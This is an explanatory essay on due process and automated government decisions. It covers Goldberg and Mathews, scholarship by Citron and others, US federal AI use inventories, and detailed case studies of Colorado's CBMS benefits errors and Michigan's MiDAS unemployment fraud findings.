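# Automated Government Decisions and Due Process: The Cases, the Legal Scholarship and What They Suggest About AI

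## Due process and the kinds of automation agencies use

Automated government decision-making is the use of software by public agencies to make, or help make, decisions about particular people, such as whether a family qualifies for food aid, whether a worker claimed unemployment pay dishonestly, or which household a social worker should visit. Some of this software only applies written rules to the answers on a form, and some estimates probabilities from past cases. More recently, agencies have added language models, AI systems that generate text in response to written instructions. The term "automated decision" covers both decisions that software makes alone and those in which an official merely adopts the software's output.

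The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution bar the federal government and the states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Courts read this to require the government to give notice and a fair chance to be heard before it takes away liberty, property or a benefit it has already granted. In the leading cases, courts assumed that decisions involved a caseworker, a paper file and a supervisor. Since 2008, legal scholars have asked how much of this protection remains when a computer program does the caseworker's job.

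### What agencies do

An agency is a public body that carries out the law in one field, such as taxes, disability pensions or child protection, and agencies together make up the administrative state. Their work comes in two forms. In rulemaking, an agency uses power delegated by the legislature to write a general rule, and in the US it usually has to publish a draft and take public comments first. In adjudication, it applies the rules to one person. Suppose a county pays a heating allowance. "No household with more than $3,000 in savings may receive the allowance" is a rule. "Ms Ortega has $3,400 in savings, so her allowance stops in May" is an adjudication. The right to an individual hearing applies only to adjudication, so people who dislike the savings limit itself have to challenge it through the comment process, the courts or elections.

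Software blurs this line. Whoever programs the savings limit has to decide what counts as savings, such as whether to include a prepaid funeral or money held for a child. That decision then binds every household in the county as a published rule would, though nobody published it. The law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron catalogued problems of this sort in 2021. According to the summary of their work in Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), agencies can end up making rules by revising a model instead of asking for comments, and can leave courts with almost no record to review. Citron had argued in 2008 that government by code needed its own "technological due process."

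### Goldberg and Mathews

In the late 1960s, a New York City caseworker who doubted that a person was eligible for welfare first discussed those doubts with the recipient. If a unit supervisor then agreed that the person was ineligible, the city sent a letter giving its reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record and could add a written statement. If that official agreed too, the payments stopped at once. Only afterwards could the recipient appear in person before an independent state hearing officer and question witnesses, and counsel conceded that these hearings did not keep to their deadlines. One plaintiff, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, though he maintained that he did not use drugs. His payments resumed the day after he sued, and nobody ever determined whether he used drugs.

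In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government must offer a hearing before it ends a person's welfare benefits. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that welfare was a statutory entitlement for people who qualified, so the city could not treat it as a mere privilege. A person who loses it by mistake loses "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court required timely notice detailing the reasons, a chance to confront adverse witnesses and to present evidence and arguments orally, and permission to bring a lawyer, but not a full trial. The decision maker had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the original determination, had to rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and had to state the reasons and that evidence. The Court accepted New York's notice letter but rejected its procedure because recipients could not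 speak to the official who decided. It thought that most recipients could not write effectively, and that a written statement could not adapt to whatever the official seemed to find important.

Most of these requirements apply easily to software. The Court quoted an earlier case for the principle that when an action depends on findings of fact, the government must disclose its evidence so that the person can show that it is untrue. That principle applies to a database entry as well as to a neighbour's tip. Cross-examination is harder to apply, because a program cannot testify and the people who could explain it may work for a vendor, the private company that built it under contract.

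Three justices dissented. Hugo Black objected partly because the government would have to keep paying people whom its officials believed ineligible, and would rarely get the money back. He also complained that the majority had only weighed the recipient's interest against the government's, and that nothing in its opinion showed "what tomorrow's balance will be". Within six years, the Court struck a different balance in another benefits case.

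In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), an opinion that the Social Security Administration reprinted as *SSR 76-23c* (1976), the Court struck the balance the other way. Eldridge received disability insurance, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. A state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, told him by letter that it tentatively thought his disability had ended, and invited further evidence. He replied that it already had enough. The agency ended his benefits, and he sued for the kind of prior hearing that *Goldberg* had required. The Court refused, though the wait for a decision after a hearing exceeded a year. Due process, it said, generally depends on three factors:

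1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedures will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the fiscal and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The Court ruled against Eldridge on all three factors. Disability insurance does not depend on financial need, so losing benefits temporarily was likely to hurt him less than it would hurt a welfare recipient. The Court admitted, however, that a disabled worker was unlikely to find a temporary job to fill the gap. Medical reports leave less room for disputes about who is telling the truth, and Eldridge could see everything in his file. Finally, the cost of extra hearings, and of continuing benefits until they were decided, might reduce the money available for deserving claimants.

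Written as an inequality, the test requires a further safeguard when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the probability of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, p₁ is the probability once the agency adds the safeguard, L is the size of the loss to the person, and C is the cost of the safeguard per case, including payments made in the meantime to people who turn out to be ineligible. The Court did not write this formula, but it did say that the cost of a safeguard may at some point outweigh its benefit. It also said that financial cost alone is not decisive, and it counted society's assurance that the action is just as part of the benefit, which is hard to fit into L.

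The inequality is hard to apply because p₀ is hard to estimate. The parties in *Mathews* offered reversal rates for disability terminations that ran from 3.3% overall to 58.6% among appealed reconsideration decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wrongful termination costs a person $2,000 and that a $300 hearing catches every mistake. The hearing is worth $66 per case if p₀ is 3.3%, so the Constitution does not require it, and $1,172 if p₀ is 58.6%, so the Constitution does. Neither rate is p₀, because the lower one treats everybody who did not appeal as rightly cut off and the higher one covers only people who thought an appeal worthwhile. The Court distrusted such figures because claimants could add new evidence at every stage. It decided without a good estimate and gave "substantial weight" to the good-faith judgment of the officials who had designed the procedure. An agency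 that uses software could measure p₀ at fairly low cost by having staff redo a random sample of cases by hand, but the *Mathews* test does not require this.

### Contestability

Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to learn why an agency made a decision, dispute it and get it reversed. It has five elements: notice, reasons, a record, a person who can reverse the decision, and an outside forum.

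Notice means that the person learns of the decision in time to act on it. Reasons have to identify the rule and the facts, as New York's letters did, because "you no longer qualify" gives the person nothing to dispute. The record is whatever the agency has kept that would let someone check those reasons. For software, this means an audit trail that stores the data and rules behind the particular decision. Whether agencies must keep one is not fully settled. Graham (2026) reports in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* that guidance from August 2026 sets out when agencies should preserve AI-related material but offers no single approach for all of them.

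The official who hears the dispute needs the power to replace the software's result, along with the time and some willingness to do so. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, can keep an official from using that power. An outside forum is an independent hearing officer or a court. European law adds a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. These elements depend on each other. For example, a judge with full power to reverse a decision can do little if nobody stored the data that the program used.

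Philosophers of machine learning have recently given "contestability" a narrower meaning. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it as providing enough information to serve as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They separate it from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all, and from recourse, which helps a person get a better decision next time. Telling Ms Ortega that she would have kept the allowance with $400 less in savings is useful recourse if the $3,400 is hers. If the county has recorded her sister's account as hers, she needs to know where the figure came from so that she can contest the decision.

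Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, reach a similar conclusion using formal methods. They argue that standard techniques for explaining a model can show that it errs somewhere near a person's case, but that this is weak ground for reversing the decision in that case. By the decision maker's own standards, they argue, it should be enough to show that the data about the person are wrong, that the decision maker ignored evidence that would have overturned the result, or that other models equally supported by the data disagree about the person, so that the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice of model. They address only the grounds for reversal, and a person with excellent grounds still needs an official or a judge to hear the challenge.

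### Four kinds of automation

A person contesting a decision needs to find out different things depending on the software the agency used, because mistakes enter different systems at different points.

A rules engine applies written if-then rules to a person's data. Suppose a county's allowance rules ignore a child's earnings, but the programmer adds up all earnings at an address. Every household that a teenager's summer job pushes over the income limit then loses the allowance. The error was made when someone translated the law into code. A clerk who types in the wrong income can also cause a wrongful refusal, but only for one household. Each refusal on its own looks like a correct application of the income limit, but comparing fifty of them would reveal the error.

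Data matching compares records from two sources and treats a mismatch as a sign of error or fraud. The county checks its recipients against the state's vehicle register and stops payments to anyone who owns a car worth more than $15,000. Daniel Reyes, who owns no car, loses his allowance because a man with the same name and date of birth has bought a new truck. Both databases may be accurate, and the error is in the link between them. Sometimes the link is correct but the agency draws the wrong conclusion from it, as when a recipient sold the truck in March and the register still listed it in June.

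With a risk score, a number estimated from past cases for how likely an outcome is for a person or household, there are more places to look. The county can afford 500 home visits a year and uses a model to choose the households where a visit is most likely to uncover a wrongful payment. In the notation of Freiesleben and colleagues, the software flags a household when

p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is the data that the county holds, p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability and τ is the threshold. The data can be wrong. The model can be wrong, for instance because inspectors used to concentrate on one housing estate and so recorded more violations there. The threshold is a policy choice about how many blameless households the county will disturb for each wrongful payment it finds. And even when all three are in order the flag can be mistaken about the person: if 0.3 is an exactly correct probability,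 seven in ten households with that score have done nothing wrong. For a home visit this may be tolerable. As a ground for stopping payments it plainly is not.

The newest kind is the language model. For example, a county official might ask one to summarise a 60-page appeal and draft a reply. The draft could leave out a landlord's letter that would have decided the case and cite a county rule that does not exist. The error enters in the generated text, and because the text reads well, little prompts the official to check it against the file. The model also generates the stated reasons as text, so they may not describe what determined the outcome. Running the model again may produce a different letter, so an audit trail has to include the instructions, the documents supplied and the output, whereas for a rules engine the inputs and the version of the code would be enough.

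Agencies also chain these together, with a data match feeding a rules engine, say, and a language model writing the letter.

### How much of this US federal agencies do

The first broad count of federal AI use was *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 report by David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure. According to Abiri, the team surveyed 142 federal departments, agencies and subagencies, then did case studies at bodies including the Social Security Administration and the patent office, and found the same problems with documentation, explanation and procurement in field after field. The report predates the spread of language models through government and is now mainly of historical interest.

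Agencies now have to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The latest consolidated inventory, for 2025, came out in April 2026. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports much the same total but only 41 agencies and a 69% rise, which implies about 2,130 uses in 2024. The official *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) dates its consolidated 2024 list December 16, 2024, so the 1,757 figure may come from an early version of that list.

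Either growth rate overstates the change in practice. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman attributed the jump to fuller reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The total also includes plans, pilots and retired systems. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the uses that agencies have deployed or piloted at 1,818. But the inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and state and county systems, which run much of American welfare. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), lets agencies certify some uses of off-the-shelf commercial products without listing each one.

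The more relevant number for due process is 445, the number of uses that agencies labelled "high-impact". The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of them. The label applies when an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Agencies must then test the system, assess its impact, monitor it and report on appeals. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. It also matched entries across the two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded. In more than half of those cases, the reason given was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow".

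The definition may be getting narrower. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that an output generally falls outside the definition if an authorised official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, according to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* (2026). So the safeguards can depend on whether an official really reviewed the output or only signed it. That is hard to establish from outside, and automation bias can lead officials to sign without a real review.

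Documentation for high-impact uses is thin. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that Treasury inspectors examined five high-impact uses that help the IRS choose its workload and found records of data-quality testing for only one. Staff said they had also checked the data for the other four. The FBI listed 50 uses in January 2026 and had completed none of the risk requirements for its nine deployed high-impact ones. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the bureau's chief AI officer has since put the number of approved uses at 139. The additions will not be public until the next inventory.

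## Colorado's benefits software and the idea of technological due process

In September 2004, after a twenty-day pilot in a few counties, Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS), a rules engine for deciding who qualified for Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), food stamps and cash welfare. Caseworkers typed in what applicants told them, the software recommended a decision and an amount, and the caseworkers finalised both. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that programmers had coded more than 900 rules incorrectly by April 2007.

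A vendor called EDS built the engine, but the state's own programmers wrote the decision tables that held the rules. They recorded their corrections in release notes, which Citron obtained through a public-records request. Her count therefore leaves out errors that nobody had found yet, and it does not separate trivial errors from serious ones. Some of the serious ones were:

| Program | What the software did | Date of the fix |
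|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | Rejected pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility" | February 2005 |
| Food stamps | Rejected people recorded as having a "Permanent Disability" | February 2005 |
| Food stamps | Ignored phone bills as a household expense | April 2005 |
| Food stamps | Paid college students who worked less than the required 20 hours a week | July 2005 |
| Medicaid | Excluded a child's relatives because the child received Medicaid | December 2006 |
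| Food stamps | Cut off people with past drug problems, contrary to state law | February 2007 |
| Medicaid | Applied unauthorised income and asset limits to patients with breast or cervical cancer | March 2007 |

Only the rule about students led to overpayments. That matters for the remedies below, because recipients are unlikely to appeal an overpayment until the state asks for the money back.

Citron puts the number of wrong decisions in the hundreds of thousands, which is probably an upper estimate. The Denver Post reported up to 11,000 errors a month, which would total about 340,000 only if every month was as bad as the worst. The food stamp error rate, a better measure, rose from about 2.93% before the launch to 7.42% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.48%. Part of the rise could be due to the disruption that any large launch brings. In 2006 the State Auditor found at least one error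 in 72% of sampled food stamp applications and 41% of sampled Medicaid cases, though an error in a file does not always change the payment. The federal government demanded about $11.2 million for food stamps the state had issued improperly, and an appeals board reduced this only slightly.

People who lost benefits could seldom find out why. A 2005 review by the consultancy Deloitte found that CBMS displayed only "Eligibility Denied", whether the problem was income, family relationships or living arrangements. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months. For two years the website directed people who needed emergency help to a phone menu with nine options, none for food stamps or Medicaid. Caseworkers got around the faulty rules by entering fictitious data, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. The Denver Post reported on the cancer rule in May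 2005, and the state took almost two more years to correct it.

### Why the old procedures fail

Citron's argument begins with the programmer, who has to turn a law written in English into conditions that a computer can check, and who usually knows little about welfare law. Under the food stamp rules of the time, unemployed adults without children could get only three months of benefits, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer may be tempted to code only the three-month limit. Officials can cause the same problem if they have programmers copy an informal office practice that never went through public comment.

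Citron then argues that a miscoded rule is still a rule in the legal sense. The federal Administrative Procedure Act defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. She says a miscoded rule qualifies even if the state never meant to make new policy, because courts look at what an agency does. A federal appeals court once found that an agency had turned a policy statement into a binding rule by following it in about 292 of 300 cases, and Colorado applied its miscoded rules far more often than that.

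Requiring public comment is a weak remedy for most of the errors in Colorado. It could not have authorised an income limit that federal law did not allow, so the cancer patients needed a correction, and Citron accepts that agencies can fix plain programming mistakes without rulemaking. Public comment is better suited to a question that CBMS put on caseworkers' screens, which asked whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar". No federal or state policy called for this question. Either a programmer or an official decided to collect the information (the release notes do not show which), and the public had no chance to object.

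The same code also decides individual cases. Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman on food stamps who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counts a person as homeless even during a temporary stay of up to 90 days in someone else's home, and homeless people can qualify for a larger allotment. If CBMS does not classify her as homeless, the caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with the sister, a programmer may have excluded everyone who stays with relatives, or the answer to the "beggar" question may have changed the result. The Constitution entitles her to a hearing if the facts are wrong, and she should have had a chance to comment on the rule if it is new. Neither she nor the caseworker can tell which of these happened.

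Citron finds that each existing procedure depends on information that the software hides. A notice has to give reasons, but the agency has none to put in it. A hearing officer may assume that the computer is right, and courts will not disqualify an officer for that because they generally look for a personal connection to the parties. Nobody can comment on a rule they cannot see. Texas refused to release the data model of its benefits software, and the state's attorney general agreed, on the ground that release would reveal confidential client information. Citron finds this unpersuasive because the rules contain no client data. Judges have no record of why a programmer chose one reading over another. In 2008 they generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice that the Supreme Court ended in 2024. Citron thought that policy made in code deserved no such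 deference, but that in practice it got more than any other kind of policy because it was so hard to find.

Her best argument concerns the *Mathews* test, which weighs the value of a safeguard against its cost. Only an expert who reads the code can show a hearing officer that the software is wrong, and a court will think this too expensive for one person's food stamps. But once the expert has found a faulty rule and the state has fixed it, every later applicant benefits at almost no further cost. A hearing for a suspended pupil, by contrast, costs about as much the thousandth time as the first. In the notation of the previous section, with F for the expert's fee and N for the number of cases that the software will decide, the comparison should be

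N × (p₀ − p₁) × L > F

Citron says that courts should discount the future benefits to present value, but she does not write this formula. In an invented example, the expert costs $50,000 and a faulty rule wrongly takes $2,000 from one household in a hundred. The expected benefit is $20 per case, so a judge who considers only one case will refuse the expert, but the expert is worth the money over more than 2,500 cases. This assumes that the state promptly fixes what the expert finds, and Colorado's handling of the cancer rule shows that it may not.

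A state might also argue that programming mistakes are accidents, for which people can sue afterwards. In *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a state did not owe a prisoner a hearing before its guards negligently lost his package, because it could not have predicted the loss. Citron replies that officials can predict software errors, and the experience with CBMS supports her.

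### What her remedies would have caught

Testing would have helped most in Colorado. Citron wants independent policy experts to write hypothetical cases with known correct answers, and agencies to run them before launch, during the rollout and whenever the policy changes. Test cases for a pregnant woman living at home, a student with a ten-hour job and a cancer patient with some savings would have exposed three of the errors in the table before anyone lost or wrongly received a payment. A 2007 audit of the Texas system used only six test cases and found wrong food stamp decisions in four of them. Citron suggests that federal purchasing rules require software to pass such tests before a state accepts it, because a vendor that wants to submit the lowest bid will otherwise leave testing out. The federal testing requirement for "high-impact" AI binds federal agencies, so it doesn't cover a state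 system like CBMS.

Citron would also require audit trails that record the facts and the rule behind every step of a decision, and who entered the facts. CBMS had none. The State Auditor reported that it could not produce a case history, or even a list of the people it had found ineligible. With a trail, a cancer patient's notice could have cited the income limit, and a lawyer who knew Medicaid would have seen that the law contained no such limit. The state could then have searched for everyone else the limit had excluded. But a trail helps only if someone has a reason to read it, and the students who received food stamps they weren't eligible for had none.

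Under Citron's proposal, hearing officers would have to explain in detail which computer-generated facts or legal findings they relied on. An officer who had to justify the cancer limit would have looked for its source in the law and not found one. This requirement protects only people who appeal. It also depends on the audit trail, since an officer who sees only "Eligibility Denied" has little to explain.

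Citron also recommends training hearing officers about automation bias, citing studies in which people with such training examined a system's suggestions more critically. I doubt this would have achieved much in Colorado, at least with caseworkers. Citron treats the failure of their review as evidence of automation bias, but the caseworkers who entered fictitious data to get a correct result knew the software was wrong and could not change its tables. Training might have helped with less obvious errors, such as the one about phone bills.

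Publishing the code would have let welfare lawyers compare the rules with the statutes, which is roughly what Citron did with the release notes. Colorado could hardly have claimed that its decision tables were a vendor's trade secret, because state employees wrote them. But a systems analyst told Citron that deciphering the CBMS code would be slow and expensive even if the state published it. Citron also proposes review boards that would let the public comment on a system's design and testing. A board that included a few welfare recipients would probably have removed the "beggar" question.

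Of Citron's proposals, her limits on automation would have prevented the fewest of Colorado's errors. She argues that agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion, such as whether someone has extenuating circumstances, and should consider not automating interpretations that never went through public comment. But most of Colorado's known errors were in the kind of precise rules that she thinks software can apply well, such as whether a phone bill counts as an expense.

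### From benefit rules to scores

In Colorado, anyone with access to the tables could compare a coded rule with the law, but a risk score has no legal text to compare it with. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, applied due process to scores that rank people as borrowers, employees or tenants. They argued that regulators should be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that people should have a meaningful chance to challenge a score that puts them in the wrong category. A challenge can show that the data about one person are wrong, but showing that the model is wrong usually requires testing it on many people.

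Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz published *Big Data and Due Process* in the same year. According to Calo and Citron's *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Crawford and Schultz drew the elements of a fair hearing from history, scholarship and precedent and proposed applying them to data analysis, which they called "procedural data due process". They were concerned that predictions about people can do harm when the analysis evades traditional privacy protections. In later work they argued that courts should treat vendors' algorithms as state action, so that people could bring constitutional claims over them.

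Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer who sued Arkansas over the formula that set disabled people's home-care hours, told Calo and Citron that he had relied on the 2008 article in drafting his complaint.

### Does automation undermine the case for agencies?

By 2021 Citron thought that this line of work, including her own, had asked too narrow a question. She and Calo describe the usual approach as substitution, in which a machine replaces an official, some protection disappears, and scholars look for a way to restore it. They ask instead what justifies having agencies. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and courts let Congress delegate much of it because agencies have expertise, can respond quickly and can use discretion in unusual cases. If an agency hands its decisions to software it does not understand and cannot adjust, it loses the qualities that justified the delegation.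 Calo and Citron ask why Congress, if it wants automation, should not contract with the software companies directly.

Their evidence comes mostly from lawsuits. In one case, from 2011 the Houston school district used a private company's software to rate public school teachers by comparing their pupils' growth in test scores with the state average. In 2012 the district set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of teachers rated ineffective. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal court found a due process violation because teachers could not replicate their scores or challenge them. The district had never verified or audited the system. The court also noted that one teacher's wrong score could alter every other score in the district.

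Houston shows that a public body can make career-ending decisions with software it cannot check. It supports the larger claim less well, because the court needed only ordinary procedural due process to resolve the case. The court did not have to force the company to reveal its trade secrets or ask whether the school district should exist.

There are other reasons for caution. People sue over systems that fail, so lawsuits cannot show how many agencies understand their software. Calo and Citron themselves cite the finding in *Government by Algorithm* that federal agencies had built 53% of the applications in-house. They also concede that their examples come mostly from the states, so their argument depends on at least one of two "speculative" assumptions: that state agencies need the same justification as federal ones, or that federal agencies automate in a similar way. The constitutional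 test for delegation requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle", which an agency can follow without much expertise. Calo and Citron object that scholars such as Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, who think automation can satisfy existing doctrine, confuse this test with the reasons behind it.

Colorado's experience suggests a narrower version of the claim. The state's caseworkers understood the rules well enough to see when the software was wrong, and the food stamp error rate before the launch had been less than half what it was afterward. But the state lost any quick way to get the caseworkers' knowledge into the decision tables. This was a serious failure, though it does not follow that the legislature or a vendor would have run food stamps better. An agency can also use its expertise to write a precise rule and then code the rule accurately, in which case it loses very little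 by automating. Calo and Citron themselves would keep agencies and let them use technology, asking only that they choose tools that strengthen the qualities that justify having agencies.

Abiri, writing in 2026, takes up Calo and Citron's concern about legitimacy but defines it differently. For him, power is legitimate when the people subject to it widely believe it is exercised rightfully, so an expert agency with accurate software could still lack legitimacy. This makes the question partly empirical, since surveys could measure what people believe, while Calo and Citron's argument is about constitutional justification. It also leads Abiri back to the procedural repairs they thought insufficient. Where an agency cannot explain each decision, he would have it publish stable principles for the system, send short letters with reasons when the consequences are serious, and offer an impartial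 second look on a published timetable. He also wants remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual outcome. In Colorado, that would have meant changing the cancer rule for every patient as soon as one patient showed it was wrong.

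## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The agency used its rules engine to decide who had committed fraud, fine them and collect the money, and until August 2015 it let the software complete fraud cases without human review. Bridge Michigan's *Michiganders falsely accused of jobless fraud to share in $20M settlement* (2024) puts the cost of the system at $52 million. FAST Enterprises, a software company, configured MiDAS from a commercial product. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, advised the agency and managed the project.

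### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

The fullest account of MiDAS comes from a federal lawsuit that Patti Jo Cahoo and four other claimants brought in 2017. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, from December 2020, describes a case moving through these steps:

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had reported, and flagged discrepancies. Staff could also open a case, for example after an employer objected to a claim.
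2. The software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, by post or through an online account. Online users had 10 days to reply and the others had 14.
3. If no reply came in time, the agency's rules treated the claimant as having intentionally misled it. Certain answers had the same effect, even when the claimant denied giving false information on purpose.
4. The software issued a fraud finding, usually at night, and demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
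5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment and then had state and federal tax refunds diverted to the agency. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way to assess. The software followed the agency's if-then rules, called "logic trees". Staff sometimes made the finding themselves, but they used the same trees, so an unanswered questionnaire still led to a finding of fraud.

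Some of the mismatches were false because the agency, when it had only an employer's total for a quarter, spread the sum evenly over the weeks. If a man earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost his job and truthfully reported no income for the other seven, averaging would give him $500 in every week and make his seven correct reports look false. The agency's notice to one plaintiff, Khadija Cole, listed wages of $733.45 for each week from April 5 to June 28, 2014. The agency claimed back $4,706 and added a penalty of $18,824.

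CSG had recommended this averaging for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh. CSG suggested that an examiner review the software's recommendations, although an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. However, the tender document that CSG helped write required software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's March 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had repeatedly advised against the fraud trees and that nobody had acted on his advice.

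### Where notice failed

The questionnaire told claimants that someone had raised "a question of eligibility and/or qualification", but not what the agency suspected or that it would treat a failure to respond as fraud. The agency's form before MiDAS had stated both. CSG had advised making the form even clearer, but the agency ignored that part of its advice.

Many people may never have seen the questionnaire. MiDAS reviewed cases from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology, so some of the people it flagged had stopped claiming, moved house or had no reason to check an old account. Michelle Davison gave the agency a new address by phone in December 2014. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, but about two weeks later it mailed a fraud finding to the new address. She says she learned of the finding only when the tax authorities took her refund. She won a late appeal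 in May 2017. But somebody had often checked her online account, according to login records, so Judge David Lawson left the question of what she knew for trial.

When the agency found fraud, it sent the person two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid the person. The other asserted that the person had intentionally misled the agency, but gave no facts to support this. Neither mentioned that a person with good cause could appeal after the 30-day deadline.

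### What the 93 percent covers

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that a review of some of them had found the system wrong 93% of the time. That percentage covers findings MiDAS made without human involvement, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts behind it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed cases in which staff had played some part, and its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives results for about half of them. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives the final total, which covers everyone who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

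| Findings | Reviewed | Overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by MiDAS alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Made with some staff involvement, to May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| All penalties without an appeal, to August 2017 | over 62,000 | about 44,000 | 70% |

Applying 93% to all 53,633 cases would therefore overstate the number of wrongful findings. It would give about 50,000, which is more than the agency overturned in the larger final group.

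An overturned finding doesn't always mean that the person had reported their wages correctly. In 72% of the reversals up to May 2017, the agency had relied on averaged wages, which the U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed those findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, admitted that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. The 93% is best read as the share of accusations that the agency could not support on review. That is still a very bad result, because the agency should have had proof before it accused anyone.

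In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit relied on the plaintiffs' complaint in attributing the 93% figure to the state's Auditor General. The plaintiffs' lawyers later conceded that the state had never produced a report with that figure and that they had taken it from news articles. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) attributes a similar figure, 92%, to a state audit, but that figure concerns appeals, where officials upheld only 8% of fraud findings.

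The agency has said that computer errors led to false accusations against about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported more than $20.8 million in refunds in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). There is no reliable total for bankruptcies. Three of the five *Cahoo* plaintiffs filed for bankruptcy, though their debts to the agency may not have been the only cause. In January 2017 the agency went to court to stop Cahoo from clearing her debt through bankruptcy, and about a month later it reconsidered her case under a settlement.

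### The *Mathews* test with Michigan's numbers

Applying the inequality (p₀ − p₁) × L > C requires an estimate of p₀, the probability of a wrongful loss. Michigan's re-examination of tens of thousands of cases that nobody had appealed provides a better estimate than the appeal statistics in *Mathews*.

For findings that MiDAS made alone, p₀ was 93.5%. The 47.5% for findings with some staff involvement can serve as p₁, the probability with a human check. For L, the loss to the person, a low estimate is the money that the agency had to return, $20.8 million over 44,000 cases, or about $473 each. The value of the check per case is then

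(0.935 − 0.475) × $473 ≈ $218

If a check took two hours of an official's time at $50 an hour, C would be $100. Checking all 22,427 cases would then have cost about $2.2 million and prevented about $4.9 million in wrongful collections. Benefits paid while claimants waited for a check would add little to C for people like the *Cahoo* plaintiffs, whose benefits had ended before the agency accused them.

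The $473 is too low because it leaves out unpaid debts, ruined credit and months without the money. If the loss were the $24,296 that the agency eventually assessed against Cole, the check would have been worth about $11,000. But if only half of the reversals corrected real mistakes, p₀ and p₁ would both halve and the check would be worth $109, barely more than its cost.

The least reliable number is p₁, because the cases that staff handled may have differed from those they did not. A check by someone who had to follow the same logic trees would have been worth almost nothing. A check by an official who phoned the claimant, asked the employer for weekly wages and considered intent would have been worth much more. If such checks had left only 5% of findings wrong, each would have been worth about $419.

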